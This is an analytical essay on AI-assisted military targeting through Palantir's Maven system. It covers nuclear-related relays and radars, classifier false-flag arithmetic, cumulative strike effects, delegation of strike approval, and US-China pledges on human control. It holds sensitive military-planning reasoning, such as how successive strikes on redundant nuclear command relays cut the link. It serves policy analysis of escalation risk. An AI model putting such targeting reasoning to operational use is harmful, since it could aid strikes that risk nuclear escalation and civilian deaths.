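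A flag containing only an instruction to call a particular office before striking would reveal less than an explanation of the restriction. But if only one relay out of 50 had a flag, anyone who could read the database would know which one mattered, and a spy could pass that on. The agency could disguise the important relay by flagging a few ordinary ones too, but reviewers would then spend time on false warnings.

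### What imagery can show

Kristensen and colleagues use commercial satellite images to find Chinese missile bases and possible underground storage sites, and check the images against parade videos, official documents and conversations with officials. China's military has standardized its construction, so the layout of one base helps analysts interpret others. The locations of the missile brigades are now known in fair detail, but how much of the DF-26 force is nuclear remains uncertain.

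They also warn that analysts can build on one another's estimates without realizing it, until a guess looks like a fact with several independent sources. The same error can occur in a target database. If one analyst labels a brigade conventional and three others copy the label into their reports, a fifth may treat the three reports as confirmation.

Software that recognizes launchers in images is limited, like a human analyst, to what the images show. It can learn to find a launcher and perhaps to tell one model from another. To separate nuclear from conventional DF-26 units, it would need many images with verified labels, and the two kinds of unit would have to look different. If crews put both kinds of warhead on the same missile and launcher, more images of the launcher will not help the software tell them apart.

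The software might find better evidence of a nuclear role in a launcher's surroundings. Nuclear warheads need guards, special vehicles and secure storage, so unusual security around a DF-26 would be a reason to suspect a nuclear warhead. But China could hide these signs or stage them around conventional launchers, and it would have a strong incentive to do so if it learned that American software relied on them.

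### How many flags would be right?

Even a classifier that is good at spotting nuclear roles would produce mostly false warnings, because few targets have such a role. In a hypothetical example, planners nominate 1,000 targets, 20 of which have a nuclear role. A classifier that catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980 would produce 19 correct warnings and 98 false ones.

| | Nuclear role | No nuclear role | Total |
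|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 98 | 117 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 882 | 883 |

Only 19 of the 117 flags are right, or about 16%. A reviewer would find about five false warnings for every real one, and might start to approve flagged targets without looking closely. If the developers cut the false-flag rate from 10% to 1% without missing more targets, about 10 false flags would remain, and about two-thirds of all flags would be right.

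Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a system. This classifier is right on 901 of the 1,000 targets, or about 90%. A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate but miss all 20 nuclear-related targets.

The 95% catch rate is probably higher than the rate in a real war would be, because developers can measure it only on test cases whose nuclear role they already know. The test leaves out assets that an opponent has hidden successfully, and these may be the ones the opponent values most. The wartime rate could therefore be well below 95%, and nobody would be able to measure it.

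### When to hold a target

Planners could use a simple rule to decide which targets to hold for review. Let p be the chance that a target has a nuclear role, L the loss from wrongly striking such a target, and D the cost of holding the strike. If planners go ahead, the expected loss is p × L. If they hold the target, they pay D. They should hold it when

p × L > D, or equivalently when p > D / L.

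If L is 10,000 times D, planners should hold any target with more than a 0.01% chance of a nuclear role. In the example, even a target without a flag has a 1 in 883 chance, or about 0.11%, which is 11 times the threshold. Planners would therefore hold all 1,000 targets, whether or not the classifier flagged them.

| L compared with D | Hold if p is above | Targets held |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20% | none |
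| 100 times | 1% | the 117 flagged |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | all 1,000 |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | all 1,000 |

The classifier is useful for this decision only if L is between about 6 and 883 times D. If L were 10,000 times D, the classifier would have to catch about 99.6% of the nuclear-related targets, with the same number of false flags, before planners could release the targets it did not flag.

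The example assumes that planners know only whether a target has a flag, but in practice they know much more. A truck carrying infantry has almost no chance of a nuclear role, and planners could release whole categories like that at once. They would still hold much of the list, including most radars, communication sites, command posts and missile units. Releasing a target at this threshold also requires more confidence than an old record can provide. The Decoder reports that the data on some targets in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, and it would be hard to claim that such records were wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

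The rule also assumes that a review always prevents a wrong strike. If reviewers catch only half the mistakes, holding a target is worth half as much and the threshold doubles to 0.02%, which hardly changes the result. But if tired reviewers approve nearly everything, holding a target achieves little except delay.

D varies greatly between targets. Delaying a strike on a fixed radar by a day may do little harm, since the radar will still be there tomorrow. Delaying a strike on a launcher that is about to fire at an aircraft carrier could lead to thousands of deaths. For a DF-26, p is also close to 1 if a "nuclear role" includes the ability to carry a nuclear warhead. The classifier then adds no useful information, and the commander has to compare L with D directly.

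L is the most uncertain number in the rule. It combines the chance that a wrong strike leads to nuclear use with the harm that use would cause, and the strikes on Russia and Pakistan are only weak evidence of that chance. A targeting staff under pressure to strike could lower L to release more of the list. Political leaders should therefore set L before the war, when that pressure is absent.

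## Political review and the cumulative effect of many strikes

Before a war, political leaders can decide how much delay to accept when a target might be nuclear. They can also review the war plan, set a rule for a whole class of targets, approve strikes one at a time, or stop every few days to assess what the campaign has done to the enemy's nuclear forces so far. Approving single strikes, which is what most people picture a president doing, is probably the weakest form of review for controlling the cumulative effect of many strikes if leaders rely on it alone.

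### What leaders can review, and when

War plans are the easiest to review because nobody is waiting for an answer. The US under secretary of defense for policy already checks that war plans follow civilian guidance, as Acton notes, and could ask why a plan calls for bombing command links on the first night. But plans go out of date once the fighting starts. NATO's target list for Yugoslavia grew from 169 when the bombing began in March 1999 to more than 900 by June, according to Benjamin Lambeth's RAND history of the air war. An official who had approved every target on the first list would have seen fewer than a fifth of those on the final one.

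A rule for a class of targets lasts longer, because it also applies to targets that nobody has found yet. President Lyndon Johnson used such a rule to keep China out of the Vietnam War. His administration barred American bombers from a strip 25 to 30 nautical miles deep along North Vietnam's border with China, and required special permission for strikes near Hanoi and Haiphong. Pilots could follow the rule by checking a map. But it depended on Johnson's willingness to refuse his commanders, and in 1967 he began to allow strikes on selected targets inside the strip.

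A rule restricting strikes on relays and radars that serve nuclear forces is harder to follow than a geographic boundary, because crews can apply it only if the target record shows the nuclear role.

The war over Kosovo is the best-known case of leaders reviewing both single targets and the campaign as a whole. NATO's plan had three phases, and all 19 members had to agree before the alliance moved from one to the next. The first phase was mainly against air defenses, the second against forces in and near Kosovo, and the third against targets throughout Yugoslavia, including Belgrade. The allies approved the second phase within days but never formally approved the third. Instead, they gradually widened the range of permitted targets until NATO was bombing ministries in Belgrade and the national power grid.

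Washington, London and Paris also reviewed sensitive targets individually. President Jacques Chirac later said that Belgrade still had bridges because France had objected to bombing them. Allied approval therefore spared some targets, though the American general in charge of the air war complained that it made the campaign slow and timid. The allies also did not see every mission, because the United States planned its stealth aircraft and cruise missile missions through a separate American channel. An ally counting targets from NATO's daily orders would have got the count wrong.

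In Iraq in 2003, the United States instead used a numerical threshold, requiring commanders to get Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld had approved all of them. His review may have been a formality, or commanders may have dropped or redesigned the worst strikes because they did not want to defend them to him. The approvals cannot settle this because there is no count of the strikes that nobody proposed.

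The Iraq threshold applied to each strike separately. If commanders had planned ten strikes and expected each to kill 29 civilians, they could have carried out all ten without asking Rumsfeld, even though the expected total would have been 290 deaths.

### Delegation to commanders since 2025

Since early 2025, US commanders have no longer needed case-by-case approval from Washington for many airstrikes, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* (2025). CBS News reported the change in late February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed it on social media with the word "Correct," according to a Washington Post article by Lamothe. An unnamed official told Military Times that under the new rules the target must already have an official terrorist designation, as reported in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on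 military airstrikes* (2025).

Under the older, slower procedure, commanders needed approval from seven decision makers, including the president, for drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, according to a leaked study that CBS News describes. Officials told reporters that this kind of review let time-sensitive targets escape. That complaint is reasonable when the target is a militant in a car. Somalia's militants have no nuclear weapons, so a mistaken strike there, however terrible for the people it kills, will not make a government fear for its deterrent.

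None of these reports concerns a war with China or Russia, and it is not public whether Hegseth also changed the sensitive-target process, which sends certain strikes to the secretary of defense or the president. The 2025 decision is therefore weak evidence about who would approve a strike on a Chinese warning radar. It is more informative about how easily an administration can change who approves strikes. President Trump loosened the rules in his first term, President Biden tightened them, and Trump loosened them again. If only policy reserves an approval for senior officials, the next president may drop that requirement, so an enemy would be unwise to count on it.

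Authority can also shift during a war. Regional commands usually write the detailed rules for using force, which include a procedure for commanders to request additional authorities as circumstances change, according to Just Security. A commander who is losing ships to Chinese missiles would have a strong case for more freedom to strike launchers. An official who refused would need an equally clear account, prepared in advance, of what the strikes might do to China's nuclear forces.

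### Who is responsible for escalation?

According to Acton, nobody in the Pentagon clearly had that job in 2018, and managing inadvertent escalation tended to fall "between the bureaucratic cracks." This could happen because regional planners think about winning the campaign, intelligence analysts describe targets, lawyers check the law of war, and specialists in nuclear command worry mostly about protecting the American system. Each group could do good work without anyone asking how Chinese leaders would interpret the combined damage.

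Acton proposed making a senior official, probably the under secretary for policy, responsible for ensuring that the Pentagon considered escalation in war planning, crisis management and decisions about which systems to buy. Buying decisions affect what an enemy can threaten. If the United States keeps relying on a few highly capable satellites for both nuclear and conventional missions, an opponent has a conventional military reason to attack them. Acton thought that teaching officers and civilians about entanglement would do some good but would not always be enough, and he wanted the official to intervene regularly.

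The under secretary could get a plan rewritten in peacetime but could not stop a strike in wartime, because combatant commanders report only to the secretary of defense and the president. A president could partly fix this by requiring the under secretary's written opinion before anyone lifts a restriction on a nuclear-related asset. The opinion would still be advice, but the secretary of defense would at least have to read an argument against the strike alongside the commander's argument for it.

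No published directive or law appears to give the under secretary, or anyone else, this specific duty. In late 2025, Kuhn suggested that the Pentagon study whether nuclear forces should count as "sensitive" targets, which implies that the matter was unsettled, at least in public. A classified order could exist, and staff who review war plans may already consider escalation without a formal assignment. In *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, Ankit Panda, a colleague of Acton's at the Carnegie Endowment, calls on the Pentagon to work out how it would show China or Russia, in a crisis, that it was not trying to eliminate their nuclear forces. An official with the proposed duty could also take on that task.

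Methods for doing the work already exist. CNA, a research organization that advises the US Navy, has published one with five phases:

1. Analysts write strategic profiles of the adversary, the ally involved and the United States.
2. They carry out an "escalation audit" of a proposed course of action, looking for thresholds it might cross on any side.
3. They work out what crossing those thresholds would do to the campaign and to wider strategy.
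4. They check whether the course of action still fits US foreign policy.
5. Where possible, they try it out in a simulation such as a tabletop game.

RAND developed a framework for two US Army commands, one of them responsible for the Pacific, to assess the escalation risk of particular American actions. These methods exist, but that does not mean planners must use them. An audit of a plan also describes the enemy as it was before the first strike. After a week of bombing, the same strike could have a very different effect, and the staff would have to repeat the audit to find out.

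### Six relays

Suppose a country sends its nuclear launch orders through six identical radio relays. An order gets through if at least one relay works. Each relay works with probability 0.8, independently of the others, because equipment breaks down and weather interferes. The order fails only if every remaining relay fails, so with n relays left, the chance that it gets through is

1 − 0.2ⁿ.

An attacker destroys the relays one at a time, each for a good conventional reason, because they also carry orders to air-defense units.

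| Relays left | Chance an order gets through | Loss from the latest strike |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.99% | none yet |
| 5 | 99.97% | 0.03 points |
| 4 | 99.84% | 0.13 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.64 points |
| 2 | 96% | 3.2 points |
| 1 | 80% | 16 points |
| 0 | 0% | 80 points |

The first four strikes together reduce the chance by about 4 percentage points. The fifth reduces it by 16 and the sixth by 80, which cuts the link completely. Each strike reduces the chance five times as much as the one before, although the relays are identical. The target record for the sixth relay could match the first one's word for word, so even a careful reader could not tell from that record that the sixth strike has a much larger effect.

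A reviewer who knew that only two relays were left would probably notice the problem before the fifth strike. But the reviewer's folder may still describe the relay as "one of six," which was true when an analyst wrote it. A reviewer relying on that description would count every strike as a loss of 0.03 points.

Approving several strikes at once causes the same error even when the records are current. Suppose six relays are working on Monday, and three reviewers each approve strikes on two different relays. Each reviewer correctly calculates that those two strikes would leave four relays, but aircraft carry out all six strikes that night and leave none. This becomes more likely when software nominates targets faster than one person can read them and the staff divides up the backlog.

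The defender may also become alarmed well before the fifth strike. To the attacker, the chance that an order gets through has fallen only slightly, from 99.99% to 96%. The defender's generals are more likely to think about the chance that an order fails, which has risen 625-fold, from 1 in 15,625 to 1 in 25. They have also lost four of their six relays to strikes and may reasonably expect to lose the other two. If they plan to disperse missiles or delegate launch authority before the link is gone, they will want to do it now.

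Real networks are more complicated than this. Large nuclear powers can send orders in several ways, including by satellite and from aircraft, so six bombs are unlikely to stop Russia or China from sending them. Relays are also not fully independent. If all six depend on one power station, a single strike on the station does the damage of six, and reviewers who only count relays will miss this. If each relay serves a different missile base, the first strike does visible harm, because one base loses contact immediately. The pattern in the table applies to systems with interchangeable backups, which keep the system working after the early losses and so make those losses look unimportant to a reviewer.

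### Keeping a running total

The remedy is to count. A staff could keep a running total of the damage to the enemy's nuclear-related assets and compare each new strike with what is left. For the relays, it would need to include:

- strikes that commanders have approved but not yet carried out
- damage by allies and by other US commands, including jamming and cyberattacks
- damage that nobody intended, such as a bomb aimed at an airfield that cuts a buried cable
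- power stations, cables and other things that several relays share
- repairs, and new relays that the enemy brings into service

The political review would also have to cover launchers, submarines and warning sensors. An enemy that has lost half its relays may tolerate the loss if its missiles are safe, but may feel desperate if the attacker is also hunting them.

The secretary of defense's office, or one close to it, should keep this total. A regional commander may not know about every cyber operation or allied strike, and has an incentive to interpret the total leniently. Keeping the total would also give Acton's proposed official a specific daily task during a war.

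With a running total, leaders could require that a minimum number of targets survive instead of banning all strikes on them. A president might order that at least three of the six relays remain intact, which keeps the chance of an order getting through at 99.2%. Commanders could then attack three without further permission, but would need a new decision to attack a fourth. This sacrifices less military advantage than sparing all six. But the enemy can route its air-defense traffic through the surviving relays, and commanders may treat the three permitted strikes as an allowance to use up.

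The floor works only if the attacker has counted the relays correctly. Suppose two of the three spared relays never carried nuclear orders. The president would think an order had a 99.2% chance of getting through when the real chance was 80%, and a strike on the third relay would cut the link. A hidden seventh relay would cause the opposite error, so an order would still have an 80% chance of getting through after the attacker thought it had destroyed the whole network. Intelligence agencies can reduce these errors but cannot rule them out, because the defender has good reason to hide its most important backups.

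Damage assessment adds more uncertainty. If each strike has only a 75% chance of destroying its relay, an order still has about a 98% chance of getting through after four strikes and a 74% chance after all six. But planners who are unsure whether a relay is destroyed tend to hit it again, and those repeat strikes push the chance of an order getting through toward zero. A total that counted only "confirmed destroyed" relays would understate the damage while clouds or jamming kept the attacker from getting clear images.

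The total also could not show what the defender believes. In the first hours of a war, Beijing might know less about its own network than Washington does. If a power cut silences two relays, Chinese commanders may think American strikes destroyed them. The staff cannot know what losses would persuade China's leaders that a disarming strike had begun, and the leaders may not know either. A total that looks safe is therefore only weak evidence that strikes can safely continue, although a bad total is still a good reason to stop.

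### What the pledges of human control cover

Governments have made several promises to keep people in control of military AI. Most concern a state's decision to use its own nuclear weapons, and no published pledge by the United States or China restricts AI-assisted conventional strikes on another state's nuclear forces.

In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed in a nonbinding statement the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, partly because Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere. In the US defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which has more legal weight, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry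 out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States, Britain and France made a somewhat broader pledge earlier, in 2022, promising human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the three governments did not mention AI in the document containing this pledge, and that the State Department put similar words in a draft declaration on military AI but removed every reference to nuclear weapons from the final version.

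Shanahan is a retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon program that first applied AI to drone video. His main worry is that AI in ordinary intelligence and targeting systems could distort what a president believes during a nuclear crisis. That is a good reason to interpret "informing" broadly, but even a broad interpretation protects only the quality of a state's own nuclear decisions. If American software proposes strikes on six Chinese relays and American officers approve them, China may soon have to make a nuclear decision even though the United States has not made one.

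*Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (Arms Control Association, 2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, is closer to this problem. It describes a staff that would normally check whether a planned attack puts pressure on the enemy's strategic forces. If the staff relies on software trained on poor data, the staff may give escalation less weight than before and strike nuclear command sites unintentionally. The paper recommends talks among nuclear powers about such software and a binding rule that an autonomous weapon must shut itself off if it loses contact with its operators. Ukraine's security service says that in June 2025 some of its drones continued toward Russian bombers after losing their signal. The rule would have forbidden this, but it would not have affected the choice of those bombers as targets.

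The newer US-Chinese talks deal with AI more generally. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China called them an AI dialogue, but the two announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise nearly identical, and neither mentions nuclear forces or targeting. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification and suggests judging them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding. Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agenda of testing advanced models, keeping them under human control and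 warning each other of serious incidents, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. This is the closest thing to a pledge about conventional war, and it would apply to a conventional air campaign. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that AI should always remain under human control.

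Even Bessent's version of the promise is easy to keep, because a president who orders a campaign and an officer who approves 80 targets an hour both count as human beings involved in launching it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A clear definition would help with that, but it would not protect the relays, because people could make every decision themselves and still choose to destroy all six.

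Two scholars in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue have proposed limits on using AI to attack nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a red line against AI attacking such systems autonomously, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different practices. Neither government has endorsed these ideas, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Both proposals are meant to stop a machine from starting an attack, so neither would prohibit a missile strike on an NC3 relay if a general had approved it.

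A promise not to attack the other side's warning radars or command links would fit better in talks about nuclear weapons than in talks about AI. At the Shenzhen summit, China, Russia and the United States said they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not say what it would cover, according to the text Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In 2018, Acton thought reciprocal limits on threats to dual-use command systems had no chance, given how bad relations were, but that talks to build a shared understanding of the danger were more realistic.

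Communication during a war might still help. If software misidentified a relay as an ordinary radio mast and an American missile destroyed it, Washington could use the new incident channel to say so. China's leaders would probably find that explanation less convincing after the fourth relay than after the first. The channel would also help only if China answered. US and Chinese defense officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication on November 2 and 3 but announced no specific agreements, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Beijing had suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 because the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two countries did not agree to restore it until November 2023.

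## How AI target nomination changes the time left for review

Political leaders and targeting staffs can withhold a target only if someone looks at it before the strike. The US military now uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to propose targets, and the software can propose them much faster than people can examine them. Staffs therefore have to decide which proposals to examine carefully and what to do with the rest.

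### From sensor feeds to a strike order

The software grew out of Project Maven, the drone-video program that Shanahan led, and has since replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data, according to the Pentagon AI chief quoted in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told military leaders in March 2026 that Maven would become a program of record, which brings stable long-term funding.

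The software takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Computer vision then detects and classifies vehicles, buildings and weapons in the imagery. SoylentNews describes a map on which yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

Staff also have to connect each detection to what the military already knows about the place. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that Palantir's software can search the area around a proposed target for listed sites. The user decides which lists to use, how far out to search and how many times to run the check. Every search includes the global no-strike list, but missile-warning radars are normally not on it, so the search would reveal one only if someone had added another list that contained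 it.

Maven then prioritizes targets and suggests weapons and an order of attack, according to International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations of the last steps, in which a user selects a detected target, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result through surveillance feeds. The user may also consider how the enemy would react, but that isn't part of the comparison, and none of the demonstrated steps requires it.

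Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that AI "picking the targets" is "not what's happening" (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He may well be right about who gives the order, but the software has already ranked the proposals, and someone who approves one in a hurry knows mainly what the screen shows about the target.

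### Detecting an object and summarizing a file

Image recognition can identify an object correctly without showing what it is used for. One night in 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The passengers said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

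Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people then had to judge in the middle of a raid whether it was a threat. Staff who found a DF-26 launcher under a bridge would face a similar problem, because the image would not show whether the missile carried a nuclear or conventional warhead.

Language models, by contrast, mostly search and summarize what analysts have already collected. A BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, describes analysts organizing satellite and drone imagery in Maven, then feeding the data into language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also frequently used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. A brief that short could easily omit a free-text remark about a radar's nuclear role, and a commander who read only the brief would not know that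 the file contained a warning.

The best-known of these models in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. Maven was already detecting vehicles in 2019, several years before Anthropic released Claude, so NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* overstates Claude's role when it calls the model Maven's "brain." On February 27, 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to remove safeguards, citing concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, a Reuters report carried by the Singaporean news site CNA, says Palantir had built several of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude and would have to rebuild parts of the software. The Pentagon announced on October 5 that it had stopped using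 Claude.

Several models have replaced Claude. Sankar says the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with openly available ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that users choose a model when they build an application. Two staffs could therefore get different summaries of the same target file. A test showing that one model reliably kept nuclear warnings in its briefs would not cover a staff that used another.

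### Why a ranking can favor shared relays

Maven's ranking formula is not public, but a simple example shows how a reasonable formula could go wrong. Planners often want to hit well-connected sites because destroying one disrupts more of the enemy's forces. Suppose three radio relays pass messages between military units, and the software scores each relay by the number of pairs of units it connects. A relay that serves n units connects n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

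| Relay | Conventional units | Nuclear units | Pairs connected | Pairs of conventional units only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 66 | 28 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

Relay B ranks first because it serves four nuclear units, and without them it would rank last. Relays that serve both nuclear and conventional forces tend to have more users than relays that serve only one, so this formula moves dual-use sites up the list. This happens even if the software has no information about nuclear weapons, because it only has to detect that 12 units use the relay.

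A commander who wants to disrupt air defenses could tell the software to count only conventional units, which would put B at the bottom. But that works only if analysts know which four units are nuclear.

Another formula would score a relay by counting the pairs that lose contact when an attacker destroys it. Relays with backups would score low, so the formula would favor sparing many nuclear links at first, since nuclear states build spares into their command systems. In the earlier example of six interchangeable relays, destroying one disconnects nobody, so all six score zero. But once five are gone, every unit depends on the sixth, which then gets the highest possible score. The software would recommend striking that relay most strongly just when its loss would cut off nuclear orders completely.

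### Removing restricted targets before the ranking

Suppose relay B is on the restricted target list. If the software ranks all the relays before removing B, planners may learn that the best target is off limits, which gives them a strong argument for an exception. The software may also have chosen other targets, such as an air-defense battery guarding B, on the assumption that aircraft would destroy B. If the battery remains a target after B is removed, striking it loses much of its military purpose, and the enemy may think the attacker is clearing a path to a nuclear relay.

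Removing B as a possible target before the ranking avoids this problem, because the plan never depends on destroying B. The software should still include B in its map of the network and its calculations, but not allow anyone to select it as a target without the required approval. If other units could switch to B when relay A fails, a map without B would exaggerate the effect of destroying A. Planners would also get no warning that a bomb meant for the building next door might hit B.

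Even with that rule, the software might propose a strike on the power station that supplies B. The strike would silence the air-defense units, as the commander wanted, but it would also cut the nuclear link without hitting any restricted site. To prevent that, the restriction must cover loss of the link as well as damage to the relay, and someone must already have recorded the relay's power source.

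Early filtering can keep commanders from ever seeing the restricted targets. They then cannot tell how much military advantage they are giving up, and they may miss a case that justifies an exception. The software could show these targets on a separate, unranked list, with the name of the official who can approve a strike.

### The pace of strikes on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, provides some public figures on the pace of strikes. Maven generated more than 1,000 strike options on the first day, and about 900 strikes took place in the first 12 hours, according to NDTV. That is one strike every 48 seconds on average. After three weeks, the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, or one every three to five minutes, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026). By April, the United States and Israel together had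 carried out more than 11,000 strikes, according to International Business Times Australia. Strike counts can't be compared directly with target counts, because one target can take several strikes.

According to Sankar, planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and one person can now do it in four hours. If the 50 planners worked 80 hours each, they spent about four hours of work on each strike, while one person working for four hours would have about 14 seconds per strike. These are a vendor's figures for planning, and other people may check the strikes afterward, but a planner cannot read a target file in 14 seconds.

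SoylentNews repeats an older comparison from a 2024 Georgetown University study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. With Maven, about 20 people in the corps reportedly matched the output of a targeting cell that had 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison describes an earlier version of Maven and spans two decades in which sensors and computers improved in many other ways.

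### More flags than reviewers

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets a day and flags 117 of them as possibly nuclear-related, as in the earlier classifier example. If each review takes a team two hours, a team staffed in shifts around the clock can review 12 targets a day. Four such teams can review 48, leaving 69 unreviewed each day. Reviewing all 117 would take ten teams, or four teams that finished each review in about 49 minutes.

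Only 19 of the 117 flags are correct. If the teams review targets in random order, they will reach about eight of those 19 and leave about 11 unreviewed. What happens to those 11 depends on how the military handles unreviewed targets.

| Rule for unreviewed flagged targets | Nuclear-related targets released without review, per day | Ordinary targets held, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Release | about 11 | 0 |
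| Hold | 0 | about 58 |

With the same software and reviewers, one rule allows unreviewed strikes on 11 flagged nuclear-related assets a day, while the other holds flagged targets until a team reviews them. Under either rule, a strike on one more such asset goes ahead because the classifier failed to flag it. Holding the unreviewed targets takes about 6% of targets off the commander's list for the day. That may be tolerable for fixed sites, but the backlog would grow by 69 targets a day and reach 483 after a week. A mobile launcher would probably have moved by the time a team reviewed it.

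The rule for unreviewed targets also affects how quickly reviewers should work. If the military releases unreviewed targets, four teams working carefully catch about 41% of the flagged nuclear-related ones. Reviewing all 117 for 49 minutes each would be better if those shorter reviews catch more than 41%. If the military holds unreviewed targets, there is less reason to rush, because a slow review delays some legitimate strikes but lets no flagged target through unexamined.

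The shortage would be worst at the start of a war. If the same share of nominations is flagged, four teams can keep up with about 410 nominations a day, which is within CSIS's range for the later weeks of the campaign against Iran. They would fall behind with 1,000 on the first day, when the enemy's leaders know least about what the attacker intends. Reviewers could examine many first-day targets in peacetime, since planners know about them in advance, but not the targets that the software finds during the fighting.

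The stage at which the review takes place also matters. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the agency that then oversaw Maven, said in March 2026 that the system could generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. At that rate, the same two-hour review would need 234 teams working at once. No air force could attack 24,000 targets a day, so reviewers should concentrate on the targets that commanders intend to strike.

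### Has the saved time gone into checking?

Staffing ten three-person review teams across three shifts a day would take 90 people, before allowing for days off. The Georgetown comparison implies that the software reduces the staff needed by 1,980, so a military that gets this much help from it could spare enough people to check its output.

Sankar says in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning* that planners can now make 30 attempts at a plan instead of one, and end up with a more accurate plan. This could also help with nuclear-related assets, because a staff could compare a plan that destroys a relay with several that spare it, and show the commander how much longer the plans that spare it would take.

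There is little public evidence that the US military has used the time this way. Sankar told Fox News that American forces carried out more than twice as many strikes per day as in earlier conflicts of this scale, so at least some of the added capacity went into striking faster. A Brennan Center report cited by SoylentNews found that Hegseth had closed the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and halved the staff of its operational testing office. Both offices could have looked for weaknesses in AI-assisted targeting, though approving individual strikes was not the main job of either.

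Al-Monitor notes that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long people spent on each target. An unreleased Pentagon review of the strike on a school in Minab may contain better evidence. Officials involved in the review told Bloomberg of overreliance on Maven, but Sankar calls that account inaccurate, according to Banner and Backbone's *Palantalk*.

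### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's investigation of an earlier use of Maven. The software arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that hosted US special forces, in December 2017. Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before and 153 in the two years after. Documented civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

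Most of that rise came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from about 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 19 fewer than actually died. One or two unusually deadly strikes could account for the difference.

The comparison cannot show how much AI contributed. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified, so outsiders cannot compare AI-assisted strikes with the rest. In the same period, Washington also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities," loosened its targeting rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths even without Maven.

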